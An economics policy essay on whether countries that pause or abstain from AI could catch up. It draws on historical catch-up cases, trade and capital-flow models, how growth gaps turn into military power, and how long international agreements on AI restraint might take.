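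**China.** The Qing court turned down a British request for wider trade in 1793 and confined Western merchants to Canton until 1842. Officials began building modern arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s, but in 1877 the government bought the country's first railway and tore it up. China's income per head fell from about 35 percent of Britain's in 1820 to 17 percent in 1870 and 11 percent in 1913. By 1978, after civil wars, a Japanese invasion and decades of central planning, it was about 8 percent of Britain's.

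Refusing technology was only one of these causes. China's recovery began when the government let farmers sell their crops, admitted foreign firms and encouraged manufacturers to learn from them. After more than four decades of very fast growth, average income in China is still well below half that in the United States.

North and South Korea had similar incomes when Korea was divided in 1945, as far as anyone can tell. South Korea bought foreign machinery, licensed foreign designs and sold its products to demanding customers abroad. Its income per head grew by nearly 7 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, when it reached about three times North Korea's. The Bank of Korea recently estimated the ratio at about 30. North Korea traded little, lost Soviet support around 1991, suffered a famine and has never begun to recover. Central planning and sanctions also hurt it, so isolation from technology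 cannot explain the whole gap. But the comparison does show that a government can keep up a ruinous policy for decades.

Recovery in Japan and China started with a change of policy, but its length depended on schools, firms and investment. A rich democracy that paused AI for five years would still have all three. Japan's case is the most worrying for such a country because, even with a capable government and open access to foreign technology, Japan gained very little on Britain in the first 45 years.

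### The fastest recoveries on record

Heuristics Research, an anonymous website, puts growth in China's income per head at about 8 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which matches official statistics. It puts Japan's at 9 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, but that is the growth rate of total output. Maddison's figures imply about 8 percent per head. The table compares growth in both countries with US growth over the same years.

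| Country and period | Yearly growth per head | US growth per head | Yearly gain on the US | Time to close a fivefold gap at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1950–73 | 8.1% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 30 years |
| South Korea, 1960–90 | 6.8% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 39 years |
| China, 1980–2020 | about 8% | about 1.6% | about 6% | 26 years |

No large country has kept income per head growing much faster than 8 percent a year for two decades. If that is a hard limit, no lagging country could catch up with a frontier growing at 10 percent. The ratio of the frontier's income per head to that of a country growing at 8 percent would double every 38 years, or every six and a half years if the frontier grew at 20 percent.

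Eight percent a year is probably not a hard limit on catch-up growth. Countries could grow that fast because they copied decades of other people's progress, and they grew no faster because training workers and building factories takes time. If machines did that work, lagging countries could build faster too. To gain 5.5 percent a year on the leader, as Japan did, they would have to grow at 16 percent when the leader grew at 10, and at nearly 27 percent when it grew at 20. Even gaining 5.5 percent a year, a country that had fallen fivefold behind during a ten-year delay would need another 30 years to catch up.

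Catch-up also looks different when measured in years of the leader's progress. Japan's income in 1950 was about what America's had been in the early 1850s, and by 1973 it had reached America's level of about 1961. Japan had covered some 109 years of American growth in 23, or nearly five years' worth each year. If a follower starts $D$ years behind and covers $s$ years of the leader's path each year, it catches up after

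$$\frac{D}{s-1}$$

years. With a ten-year lag, that is 50 years if $s$ is 1.2, ten years if $s$ is 2, and less than three at Japan's postwar speed.

But Japan was repeating a path on which incomes had grown by less than 2 percent a year. If the leaders' incomes grew by 20 percent a year, a country following them would have to more than double its income every year to catch up as quickly relative to their pace as Japan did. Binder's estimates suggest that a fully automated industry might just manage that, but only by reinvesting nearly everything it made. The historical record therefore suggests that a country could recover quickly from a short delay only if it could buy or build its own self-reproducing industry.

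### How quickly AI is spreading

The models themselves spread fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. At 20 percent annual growth, a four-month lag costs only about 6 percent of income. If the quality of available models were all that mattered, almost any country could end a delay cheaply.

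A country also needs data centres to run AI models. Developing economies have less than a quarter of the world's data-centre capacity, and the 24 poorest have less than a tenth of one percent, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Such controls cannot stop anyone from downloading a model, but they limit how many copies a country can run, and an economy of AI workers would need many copies.

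Actual use also rises with income. The Council of Economic Advisers found that low-income countries account for very little of the world's generative AI use, and data from Windows devices show that people in poorer countries use language models less. Neither measure is a good guide to output, because asking a chatbot for advice and running a factory with AI both count as use.

AI might still spread faster than earlier technologies if, as Latham-Proença hopes, it supplies expertise that is scarce in poor countries. Sometimes information is all that people lack. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) gives the example of fishermen in Kerala, India, who took up mobile phones quickly because the phones let them compare prices in several markets before deciding where to land their catch.

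Many early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, stood idle because farmers lacked credit, fuel and repair shops, and because the machines suited countries where labour was expensive. Robots could run into the same trouble where wages are low. Across countries, the number of robots per worker rises by roughly 1.5 to 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in wages. AI that works through a phone is more like the Kerala case, but the largest growth forecasts depend on AI that needs robots and reliable power, which is more like the tractors.

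### The IMF working paper on AI and catch-up

Imam and Temple ask what AI would have to change for poor countries to catch up. They sort countries into four groups by productivity relative to the United States and record 1,097 five-year moves between or within the groups. Countries take an average of 44 years to leave the lowest group. This average equals $5/p$, where $p$ is the chance of leaving in any five-year period, so $p$ is about 11 percent. Countries acquire machines and schooling more easily than they learn to use them productively, since the same calculation gives 16 years for capital per worker and 32 for education and skills.

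They then change the chances of moving up in two AI scenarios.

| Scenario | Chance of leaving the lowest group in five years | Average time to leave | Share of countries in it after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pattern continues | 11% | 44 years | 48% |
| AI helps countries at every level | 17% | 29 years | 34% |
| AI mainly helps countries with stronger skills | 9% | 59 years | 55% |

Imam and Temple chose the size of these changes themselves and did not estimate them from data on AI, so the table is not a forecast. It does show that small differences can have large effects, since an extra 6 percentage points in each five-year period shortens the average country's catch-up by 15 years. Even in the favourable scenario, catching up takes decades, though the model draws on a period when the frontier moved slowly and no machine could do a whole job.

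The scenarios also show that AI can reach every country and still leave the poorest further behind. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, gives a similar warning in the Axios article. But he expects AI, clean energy and regional trade to make the 2030s much better for developing countries if they prepare.

### Whether a rich country would recover faster

A rich country that chose not to automate should catch up faster than a poor one. In Imam and Temple's data, countries with above-median education and skills leave the lowest productivity group after 28 years on average, and the others after 79. Much of this difference disappears once Imam and Temple account for the countries' initial productivity and wealth, but skills still predict later productivity growth. None of these countries was rich, so 28 years would be a bad estimate for Germany or Canada.

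Postwar reconstruction is a closer parallel. West Germany had lost much of its capital but kept its engineers, firms and legal institutions, and its income per head roughly doubled in the 1950s. A country that lifted an AI ban would likewise lack equipment but not skills, and its high wages would make robots worth buying.

Rich countries can also lose ground and fail to regain it. Japan made one of history's most successful recoveries, but its growth slowed sharply after the early 1990s and, as Imam points out, never returned to its earlier rate. Britain's income per head fell from 81.3 percent of the American level in 2016 to 71.6 percent in 2026, according to figures from interest.co.nz, which is equivalent to a growth gap of about 1.3 percentage points a year. Neither country had refused any important technology. Good schools and open access do not guarantee recovery, even when the frontier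 is moving slowly.

Economists could learn more from cases where a government delayed one technology and then allowed it. China did not license third-generation mobile networks until 2009, about eight years after Japan launched them, and then built one of the world's largest mobile internet industries within a few years. That suggests a capable country can skip much of what it missed, at least with a technology it can buy ready-made. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted about four weeks, too short to show anything about recovery.

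The best test of how quickly late adopters of AI catch up would compare the same industry in two rich countries, one of which permitted AI agents a few years after the other. Researchers would need to record how long the late firms took to match the early ones in output per worker, not just in the number of people using AI. Comparing hospitals or banks with factories would also show whether late firms were slowed mostly by reorganizing work or by waiting for machines and power. If late firms covered two years of the leaders' progress each year, they would need another five years to catch up after a five-year ban. If they covered only a little more than one, catching up could take decades.

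## What non-adopting countries gain and lose by trading with automated ones

A country that never catches up can still buy what automated countries make. Most of the income gaps calculated so far leave out trade, but cheap imports could make a country that doesn't automate much richer than it is today, even as it falls far behind. How much it gains depends mainly on whether automation lowers the prices of the goods it buys or the goods it sells.

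### Comparative advantage in numbers

A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner would. It has one even if the partner is better at making everything.

Suppose two countries have 100 workers each, and people in both spend half their income on food and half on manufactures. In a year, a worker in the abstaining country can make 1 unit of manufactures or 3 units of food. A worker in the partner country can make 4 units of manufactures or 2 of food. To grow another unit of food, the abstainer gives up a third of a unit of manufactures and the partner gives up 2 units, so the abstainer grows food and the partner runs factories. The partner then automates and becomes 100 times as productive in manufactures and twice as productive in food, so it is now better than the abstainer at both.

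| What the abstainer consumes | Manufactures | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 50 | 150 |
| With trade, before the partner automates | 200 | 150 |
| With trade, after the partner automates | 15,000 | 150 |

Without trade, the non-adopting country splits its workers between food and manufactured goods. With trade, it grows 300 units of food, keeps half and exports the rest. At first, it gets 200 manufactured goods for those 150 units. After automation, its partner has to give up 100 manufactured goods for each unit of food it grows itself, so it will trade 100 for each unit it imports.

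The non-adopting country's consumption of manufactures rises 75-fold, but it still produces 300 units of food, so its real GDP has not grown. The two countries started equally rich, but the partner now consumes a third more of both goods.

Actual gains would be smaller, because people spend much of their income on housing, care and other things that rarely cross borders. If a fifth of spending went on goods whose prices fell by 99 percent relative to the country's exports, real income would rise about 2.5-fold. The gains also depend on competition among foreign sellers, because a monopolist that kept charging the old price would leave the non-adopting country with its original 200 manufactures. Forethought raises this possibility for AI services if one company controls them.

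### When a partner's progress does harm

Trade leaves a country as a whole at least as well off as it would be without trade, but the country can still end up worse off than it was before its trading partner became more productive. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, showed that a partner's progress can do a country lasting harm by lowering the price of its exports.

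The food example gives this result if automation improves farming enough. In every row of the table below, the partner becomes 100 times as productive in manufactures and the abstainer consumes 150 units of food. Only the partner's productivity gain in food varies. Real income is the geometric mean of the two quantities, as in Samuelson.

| Partner's gain in food productivity | Manufactures the abstainer consumes | Its real income compared with before | Its income as a share of the partner's |
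|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 15,000 | 8.7 times | 75% |
| 100 times | 300 | 1.2 times | 1.5% |
| 150 times | 200 | unchanged | 1% |
| 300 times | 100 | 0.7 times | 0.5% |
| 600 times | 50 | 0.5 times | 0.25% |

In the last row, the abstainer has lost all its gains from trade and consumes only what it could have made alone. Its consumption can't fall any further, and if food became even cheaper, it would switch to exporting manufactures and start to gain again. Equal progress in both goods makes the abstainer slightly richer than before but leaves it with less than a sixtieth of its partner's income. A government might accept that outcome if it cared only about its citizens' living standards, but it would not if it feared its partner.

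In Samuelson's example, the United States exports one good and China another. If China quadruples its productivity in the good it exports, real income doubles in both countries. If China instead becomes 16 times as productive in the good the United States exports, US real income halves. In a version with three goods, China doubles its productivity in a good that both countries make, and the United States loses 21 percent of its income even though trade increases. Samuelson nonetheless thought that tariffs and other protection often did a country more damage than the harm they were meant to prevent.

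He also showed that a country can hurt itself by becoming more productive. If people buy little more of a good when it gets cheaper, extra output makes its price collapse, and most of the benefit goes to foreign buyers. A country that didn't automate but imported such goods would do very well.

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) finds both effects in a model of 76 economies. In its central scenario, AI raises annual growth in real income per head by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points over the next decade, depending on the country. A country that relied only on other countries' gains from AI would still benefit moderately from cheaper imports, but it would lose competitiveness, especially if it specialized in the industries that AI affects most. These estimates assume that AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, so they are of little use for predicting the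 effects of full automation.

UNU's *The Algorithm Divide* goes further and claims that comparative advantage is collapsing as a route to growth for poor countries. Comparative advantage still exists as long as relative costs differ between countries, however productive the leader becomes. But the table shows that what a country earns from it can fall to zero.

### Labour-saving technology

Many poor countries export the work of people with little schooling, in the form of clothes or simple manufactures. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, ask what happens to them when a new technology lets the world use more capital and less labour. World output is

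$$Y=K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

and the technology raises $\alpha$, capital's share of income. Output grows, but labour gets a smaller share of it, so wages can go either way. Suppose $\alpha$ rises from a third to a half. If the world has 3 units of capital per worker, output rises by 20 percent and wages fall by 10 percent. If it has 10 units, output rises by 47 percent and wages rise by 10 percent. A country with nothing but labour to sell therefore loses in the first case and gains in the second.

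A country that owns capital is better protected. If the world averages 3 units of capital per worker, the formula implies that a small step of this kind hurts only countries with less than about a fifth of that average. Rich countries have far more.

Higher returns also encourage people to accumulate capital, which raises wages again. In the version of the model with only capital and labour, workers are better off in the long run if the return on capital goes back to its old level. Adding a scarce natural resource can reverse this. If machines can replace workers completely, all the long-run gains go to the owners of the resource. Korinek and Stiglitz's results are therefore most worrying for a country with many workers, little capital and no minerals.

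### Where investment would go

Investors can move capital to wherever it earns the most, though Samuelson assumed that it stays at home. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (2020) describes a model of the consequences that Alonso, Kothari and Rehman built at the IMF with Berg and Papageorgiou. In the model, an advanced and a developing country both produce with workers, ordinary capital and robots. Firms in the advanced country use more robots because wages are higher there, so that country benefits more when robots improve. Investors then move money there to pay for robots and the capital that goes with them, and GDP in the developing country falls for a time.

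If robots replace unskilled workers but help skilled ones, the price of the developing country's exports may also fall permanently. That would discourage investment further and could lower the country's GDP in absolute terms as well as relative to the advanced country's. These effects depend on how easily robots replace workers, and the gap between the two countries grows as robots become better substitutes.

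A country that bans robots would be in a similar position, though it might be rich. Korinek and Stiglitz give a standard formula for the return that investors require in the long run:

$$r=\rho+\eta g$$

Here $g$ is consumption growth, $\rho$ is how much people discount the future, and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\eta$ at 2, growth of 2 percent goes with a return of 5 percent, and growth of 18 percent with a return of 37 percent. Firms in the abstaining country would have to pay that much too, or investors would go elsewhere. They would invest less until the remaining capital earned enough. If capital earns a third of income and wears out at a rate $\delta$, the capital stock and output settle at

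$$K\propto (r+\delta)^{-3/2},\qquad Y\propto (r+\delta)^{-1/2}$$

The table applies this to a country where a tenth of the capital wears out each year, and leaves out the country's own technical progress.

| Growth in adopting countries | Return on capital | Abstainer's capital stock | Its output and wages | Its national income if residents own the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | −40% | −15% | +4% |
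| 10% | 21% | −66% | −30% | +20% |
| 18% | 37% | −82% | −44% | +54% |

If residents own the capital, the country as a whole can become richer while its factories disappear, because its savers earn high returns abroad. If foreigners own it, national income falls as much as wages do. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) argues that economies lagging in AI are more exposed to barriers between blocs because they rely more on foreign capital and technology. A rich country that does not automate could tax its investors' foreign earnings to compensate workers. Capital controls would keep more factories at home, but the country would lose those earnings.

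The losses would take time because a steelworks can't be moved abroad quickly. If owners simply stopped replacing worn-out equipment, an 82 percent fall would take about 16 years. The decline in Alonso and colleagues' model is temporary, but it would last as long as growth abroad kept returns high.

Cheap imported machines could offset much of this. At a required return of 37 percent, equipment would be as affordable as before if its price fell by about two thirds. A country that bans AI could still import ordinary trucks and tools made by foreign robots, though buildings and roads would still be expensive to finance. In a country that allows AI, borrowing costs could even fall. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), as AI gets cheaper, a developing economy spends less on importing it, pays off foreign debt and then borrows at lower rates.

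### Which exporters would gain

Sellers of things that machines need but cannot make would do best. According to a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, demand for copper and other materials used in AI infrastructure should benefit the countries that produce them. Latham-Proença also names tourism as a likely winner, since people travel more when they have more money and robots cannot reproduce a place like Venice. Farmland could gain for similar reasons, as richer customers might pay more for Ethiopian coffee or New Zealand lamb even when cheaper synthetic versions exist.

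Not all resource exporters are safe, because AI could also help firms use less of a resource. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that oil exporters could lose the income that pays for their food imports, but they expect exporters of rare earth metals to fare very differently. Renting land and selling power to foreign data centres might also disappoint. *What will AI do to global inequality* notes that income from leases and electricity is largely fixed, so when AI becomes more valuable, most of the profit goes to the owners of chips and models.

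Exporters of goods made by low-wage workers have the most to lose from robots. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* compares a garment worker earning 3 dollars a day with an American earning 150. The robot in Coefficient Giving's example costs 50,000 dollars a year, or 137 dollars a day, so it would undercut the American but not the garment worker. If its cost halved every three years, it would match the garment worker's wage in about 17 years, or 12 if it did the work of three shifts. That would give garment exporters some time to move into other industries, if they anticipated the change.

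Exporters of office work would probably suffer sooner, because AI can already do much of it. *What will AI do to global inequality* models this case by assuming that AI replaces skilled workers but not manual ones. Skilled work becomes abundant and manual work relatively scarce, so wages in rich and poor countries converge, but incomes still diverge because most of the profits from AI go to rich countries. Poor countries would need to own around two thirds of those profits to stop the gap from widening, though in this model they don't become poorer in absolute terms.

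By the same reasoning, a rich country that does not automate would be hurt if it exports software, finance or engineering design. Its skilled workers would face falling prices abroad even if the law protected their jobs at home. The country would also get none of the profits from AI unless its residents owned shares in foreign companies.

Consumers in every abstaining country could gain from cheap goods and new medicines. But patents would keep many new drugs expensive at first, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to produce a few dominant firms serving the whole world. A poor abstaining country might wait years for a treatment that a rich one could buy immediately.

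### Whether trade could close the gap

Latham-Proença expects AI to eventually make everyone enormously better off, but he doubts that trade will help poor countries catch up. Once robots do physical work, he argues, automated economies such as China will be more competitive in manufacturing than poor ones. He sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry would become more viable than it is now. Cheap imports also do little for people who cannot afford them. Demand for minerals and tourism should rise, but he considers these opportunities narrow and thinks governments would need clever strategies to use them.

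The main counterargument comes from Davidson, who argues that AI is worth most when combined with foreign workers, factories and raw materials. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, and adds that an American ban on selling AI services abroad might lead customers to buy from Chinese competitors instead.

How much the owners of those physical inputs would earn depends on how easily cognitive work can replace them. Suppose the two start equally plentiful and earn equal shares of income, and cognitive work then becomes 100 times as abundant. Physical inputs would then earn 99 percent of income if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, but only 9 percent if it were 2. So the bottlenecks that hold back growth in adopting countries would also raise the prices those countries pay for what non-adopting countries sell.

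Latham-Proença and Davidson are partly describing different periods. While AI can do office work but robots are still poor at manual work, foreign factories and manual workers are valuable, as Latham-Proença concedes. That advantage shrinks as robots improve. A country that abstained from AI would miss part of the benefit even in the earlier period. Its factories could sell parts to automated economies, but its workers could not use foreign AI to make better ones, and buyers might prefer suppliers that did.

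### Signs to watch

The clearest sign would be the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. Today's figures mainly reflect spending on building AI infrastructure. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the global economy*, report sizeable gains for countries that export AI hardware, such as South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, and losses for countries that import it to expand their digital infrastructure. The prices of American exports with high AI content have risen over the past two years, while other export prices have fallen or barely changed. Automation has therefore not yet made advanced manufactures cheap the way it does in the food example.

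The gains are also concentrated in a few firms. Five firms earned 43 percent of South Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier.

Investment figures so far give only weak evidence that capital is leaving countries that use little AI. Aldasoro and colleagues find that business investment has grown faster in countries better prepared for AI. But DT Next's *Capital shifts* reports that foreigners put about 1.18 trillion dollars into emerging markets in 2025, well above the historical average, and attributes much of that strength to banks and official finance. If capital were leaving because of AI, real interest rates would rise and investment would fall in countries that use little AI, even those with stable governments and sound public finances.

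Economists should also compare national income with GDP. If an abstaining country's real income grew faster than its GDP, cheap imports or foreign investments would be offsetting some of what it had forgone. If its export prices fell year after year while its factories stayed busy, it would be suffering the kind of loss that Samuelson described. Garment exporters would be an early test, because their customers could start buying from automated factories in their own countries long before robots could do every job.

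## Whether a growth gap becomes a power gap before states can agree

A country that abstains from AI can get richer through trade and still have reason to fear a partner whose output grows many times faster. The threat depends on how quickly the partner could turn that output into armed forces or political pressure, and on whether governments could agree on limits first.

### From output to armed forces

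Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows at 20 percent a year while the other grows at 2 percent. After ten years, if the faster-growing country spends an ordinary 3 percent of its output on its military, the slower one would have to spend about 15 percent of its own output to match it. CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union was spending about that share on its military in the 1980s.

A lead in military budgets takes years to become a lead in forces, because a state fights mostly with ships, aircraft, bases and trained people that it paid for earlier. The table assumes that both countries spend 3 percent of output on their forces every year, 5 percent of those forces wear out each year, and both countries start with the forces they would have built up under steady 2 percent growth.

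| Leader's growth (rival at 2%) | Output ratio after 6 years | Forces ratio after 6 years | Output ratio after 10 years | Forces ratio after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 2.65 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 1.4 | 11 | 2.7 |

The leader could shorten the delay by spending a larger share of its output on its military. If it grew at only 5 percent a year but raised military spending from 3 to 10 percent of output, its forces would be 1.9 times its rival's after six years. So a decision to arm matters more than the growth rate in the early years.

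States at peace often take decades to make that decision. The United States overtook Britain in total output in the early 1870s, but the two countries did not agree on equal battleship fleets until 1922. In wartime the United States moved much faster. Its yearly output of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, partly because it already had huge car factories to convert.

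A rich country can put political pressure on another within days if the other depends on its wealth. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, the United States refused to help support the pound, and Britain accepted a ceasefire within about a week of its first air strikes. A country with less total output can also apply pressure if it controls something the richer one needs, as China did in 2025 when it used its control of rare-earth exports as leverage against the United States. A country that relied on machines imported from automated economies would be exposed to such pressure long before its rival's army had grown.

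### Which economic measures predict victory

Political scientists have long measured power with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. By this index, China overtook the United States in the 1990s, although few people at the time would have expected China to win a war between them.

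Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that gross measures of this kind, including GDP, are misleading because they ignore a country's liabilities. A large, poor population produces a lot in total but consumes most of it, which leaves little for the state to use abroad. He therefore subtracts liabilities from assets. For periods without detailed accounts, he multiplies GDP by GDP per head. He finds that this product identifies the winners of past wars and disputes more often than GDP or the composite index does.

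Beckley's earlier work supports the same conclusion. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that once he held GDP per head constant, democracy and Western culture no longer explained why some armies fought better than others. Poor countries can spend heavily on their armed forces and still lack the technology, infrastructure and educated officers to use them well. America's defeat in Vietnam is the obvious counterexample, which Beckley treats as an exception. Rich states also choose many of their wars, which may make wealth look like a better predictor of military performance than it is.

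If total output and output per head both count, a growth gap matters more than the output ratio suggests. Consider two countries that start with equal output and have equal, constant populations. If one grows at 20 percent a year and the other at 2 percent, after ten years the first would have 5.1 times the second's output, but 26 times its score on Beckley's measure, which multiplies output by output per head. With growth of 5 and 2 percent, the gap on that measure would be 1.8 times. The 26-fold figure deserves some suspicion, because income per head has in the past reflected a population's skills, while in a fully automated economy it would mostly reflect how many machines people own.

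**The Opium Wars.** In 1820, China's economy was more than six times the size of Britain's by Maddison's estimates, but British income per head was nearly three times China's. When the two countries went to war in 1839, Britain's force never grew much beyond 20,000 troops, while China had about 800,000 soldiers on its rolls. British steamships towed warships up the Yangtze, and in 1842 the British blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Qing government then ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid an indemnity. In a second war, British and French troops captured Beijing in 1860.

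Judging by GDP alone, one would have expected China to win both Opium Wars. Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, does better, but only for the second war. On Maddison's figures, China scores more than twice as high as Britain in 1820, about the same in 1850 and a third as high in 1870. Britain won the first war because it had better ships and guns and could choose where to fight, while the Qing state collected little tax and had neglected its army. China's industrial weakness mattered before it showed up clearly in any measure of total wealth. Britain used its advantage to extract concessions and never tried to conquer China. For a country that falls behind, being forced into concessions is probably a more realistic danger than conquest.

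### What protects a poorer country

Nuclear weapons make a country's safety depend much less on its wealth. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet no country can invade it without risking a nuclear attack. A leading country with five times its rival's output could afford far more missile interceptors, but a single warhead that got through could still destroy a city. Better AI might threaten nuclear deterrence more directly, by finding submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to track today.

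A country without nuclear weapons can rely on allies for protection, as Iceland, which has no army, has done through NATO since 1949. An abstaining country could likewise ally with one that automates, but it would then depend on its ally's goodwill and might have to accept its ally's terms on AI. Countries could also form alliances against the leader. Forethought deliberately leaves out whether other states would use force to stop one country from outgrowing them, so its argument for economic dominance applies only if no state attacks the leader in the early years. In the same essay, Forethought adds that many Americans would dislike shutting fellow democracies out of trade just to dominate them.

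Defending territory also usually takes fewer resources than conquering it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its economy was about nine times as large as Ukraine's, and it still failed to take Kyiv, though Ukraine had a great deal of foreign help. Military planners often assume that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength in a battle. The rule is meant only for single battles, but if it held for whole armed forces, the leader growing at 20 percent a year would need about 14 years to reach a threefold advantage with military spending at an unchanged share of output, or seven years if it raised that share to 10 percent.

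### Military capability before growth

AI may let a state avoid all these delays, which apply only when military strength has to be bought with the proceeds of growth. A better control program could improve every drone that an air force already owns, and a state could make as many copies of a hacking tool as its hardware allowed. Neither would noticeably raise GDP. The atomic bomb is the clearest precedent. The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars, around 1 percent of one year of US output, and it changed the balance of power within three years of starting in earnest.

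Governments already treat AI as a security matter. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American AI companies' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US military plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

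New weapons can still take years to give an army an advantage. In 1940, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany but lost within six weeks, largely because the German army had learned to use tanks in concentrated groups with radios and air support. An army with excellent AI would also have to reorganize around it, test it and learn when to trust it. Cyberattacks need much less of this preparation, so they are the most likely way for an AI lead to become a power gap quickly.

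A government considering restraint cannot judge its security from a growth forecast alone. It could fall dangerously behind with growth at 3 percent if a rival made a military breakthrough, or stay safe for years with growth at 10 percent if its deterrent held. A state could also keep AI out of its civilian economy but use it in its armed forces. It would then have to pay for the chips and engineers itself, while its rivals could draw on those their commercial companies already had.

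### How long agreements take

The table gives dates for five major agreements, counting from the start of formal talks on each.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signature | Entry into force | Years from start to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4.6 |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 2.9 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.5 |
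| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2.1 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | None |

The start dates used here make agreement look faster than it was. The count for the Non-Proliferation Treaty begins with the first American draft, although Ireland had first proposed a ban on spreading nuclear weapons in 1958. Chemists warned about damage to the ozone layer in 1974, 13 years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

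SALT I, which limited American and Soviet missiles, took little time to negotiate, partly because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missiles and required inspectors to visit bases and factories. Talks on it stopped for more than a year after the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983. The Montreal Protocol covered a few chemicals made by a small number of companies. An agreement on AI would have some of the advantage of having few producers, because few companies make the most advanced chips, but those chips have many uses besides the dangerous ones governments want to limit.

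The nuclear test ban treaty shows how an ambitious agreement can stall. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and India never signed. Most countries have nonetheless stopped testing, so an agreement can influence governments even if it never becomes binding.

Over a six-year negotiation, the length of the INF talks, the economy of a country growing at 5 percent a year would grow by a factor of about 1.2 relative to that of a country growing at 2 percent. At 20 percent growth, the factor would be 2.65. A shift that large would strain any bargain based on the balance of power when talks began. The leader might want better terms every year, and a cap on the number of AI chips could favour the wrong side by the time it took effect. A ban that sets the same limit of zero for both sides, as the INF Treaty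 did, is less sensitive to such changes.

Governments can act faster without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching Soviet measures eight days later. But neither side could verify much of what the other did, and the arrangement depended on unusually good relations between them.

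### Talks on AI restraint at the end of 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have started talking about AI but have not announced any limit on its development. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese government announced the same measures but called the talks an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

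Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met for about an hour in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a vaguer commitment, saying Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

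The military agreement goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Reaching it took two more years, and neither agreement is a treaty.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yet he also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, provided they did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd). If he means that condition, the prospect of faster growth makes him less willing to accept restraint. The two presidents expect to meet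 again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Commitments within the United States remain voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord does not bind foreign companies, and no court can enforce it. "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that AI company employees signed in July, may have made restraint easier for politicians to discuss, but it does not bind any government.

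**Verification.** Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and show up in satellite images. But an outsider can't easily tell what the chips inside are doing. The same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and better algorithms reduce the hardware a given model needs. Inspectors could compare electricity use, chip deliveries and computing records, but no international body yet does this for AI.

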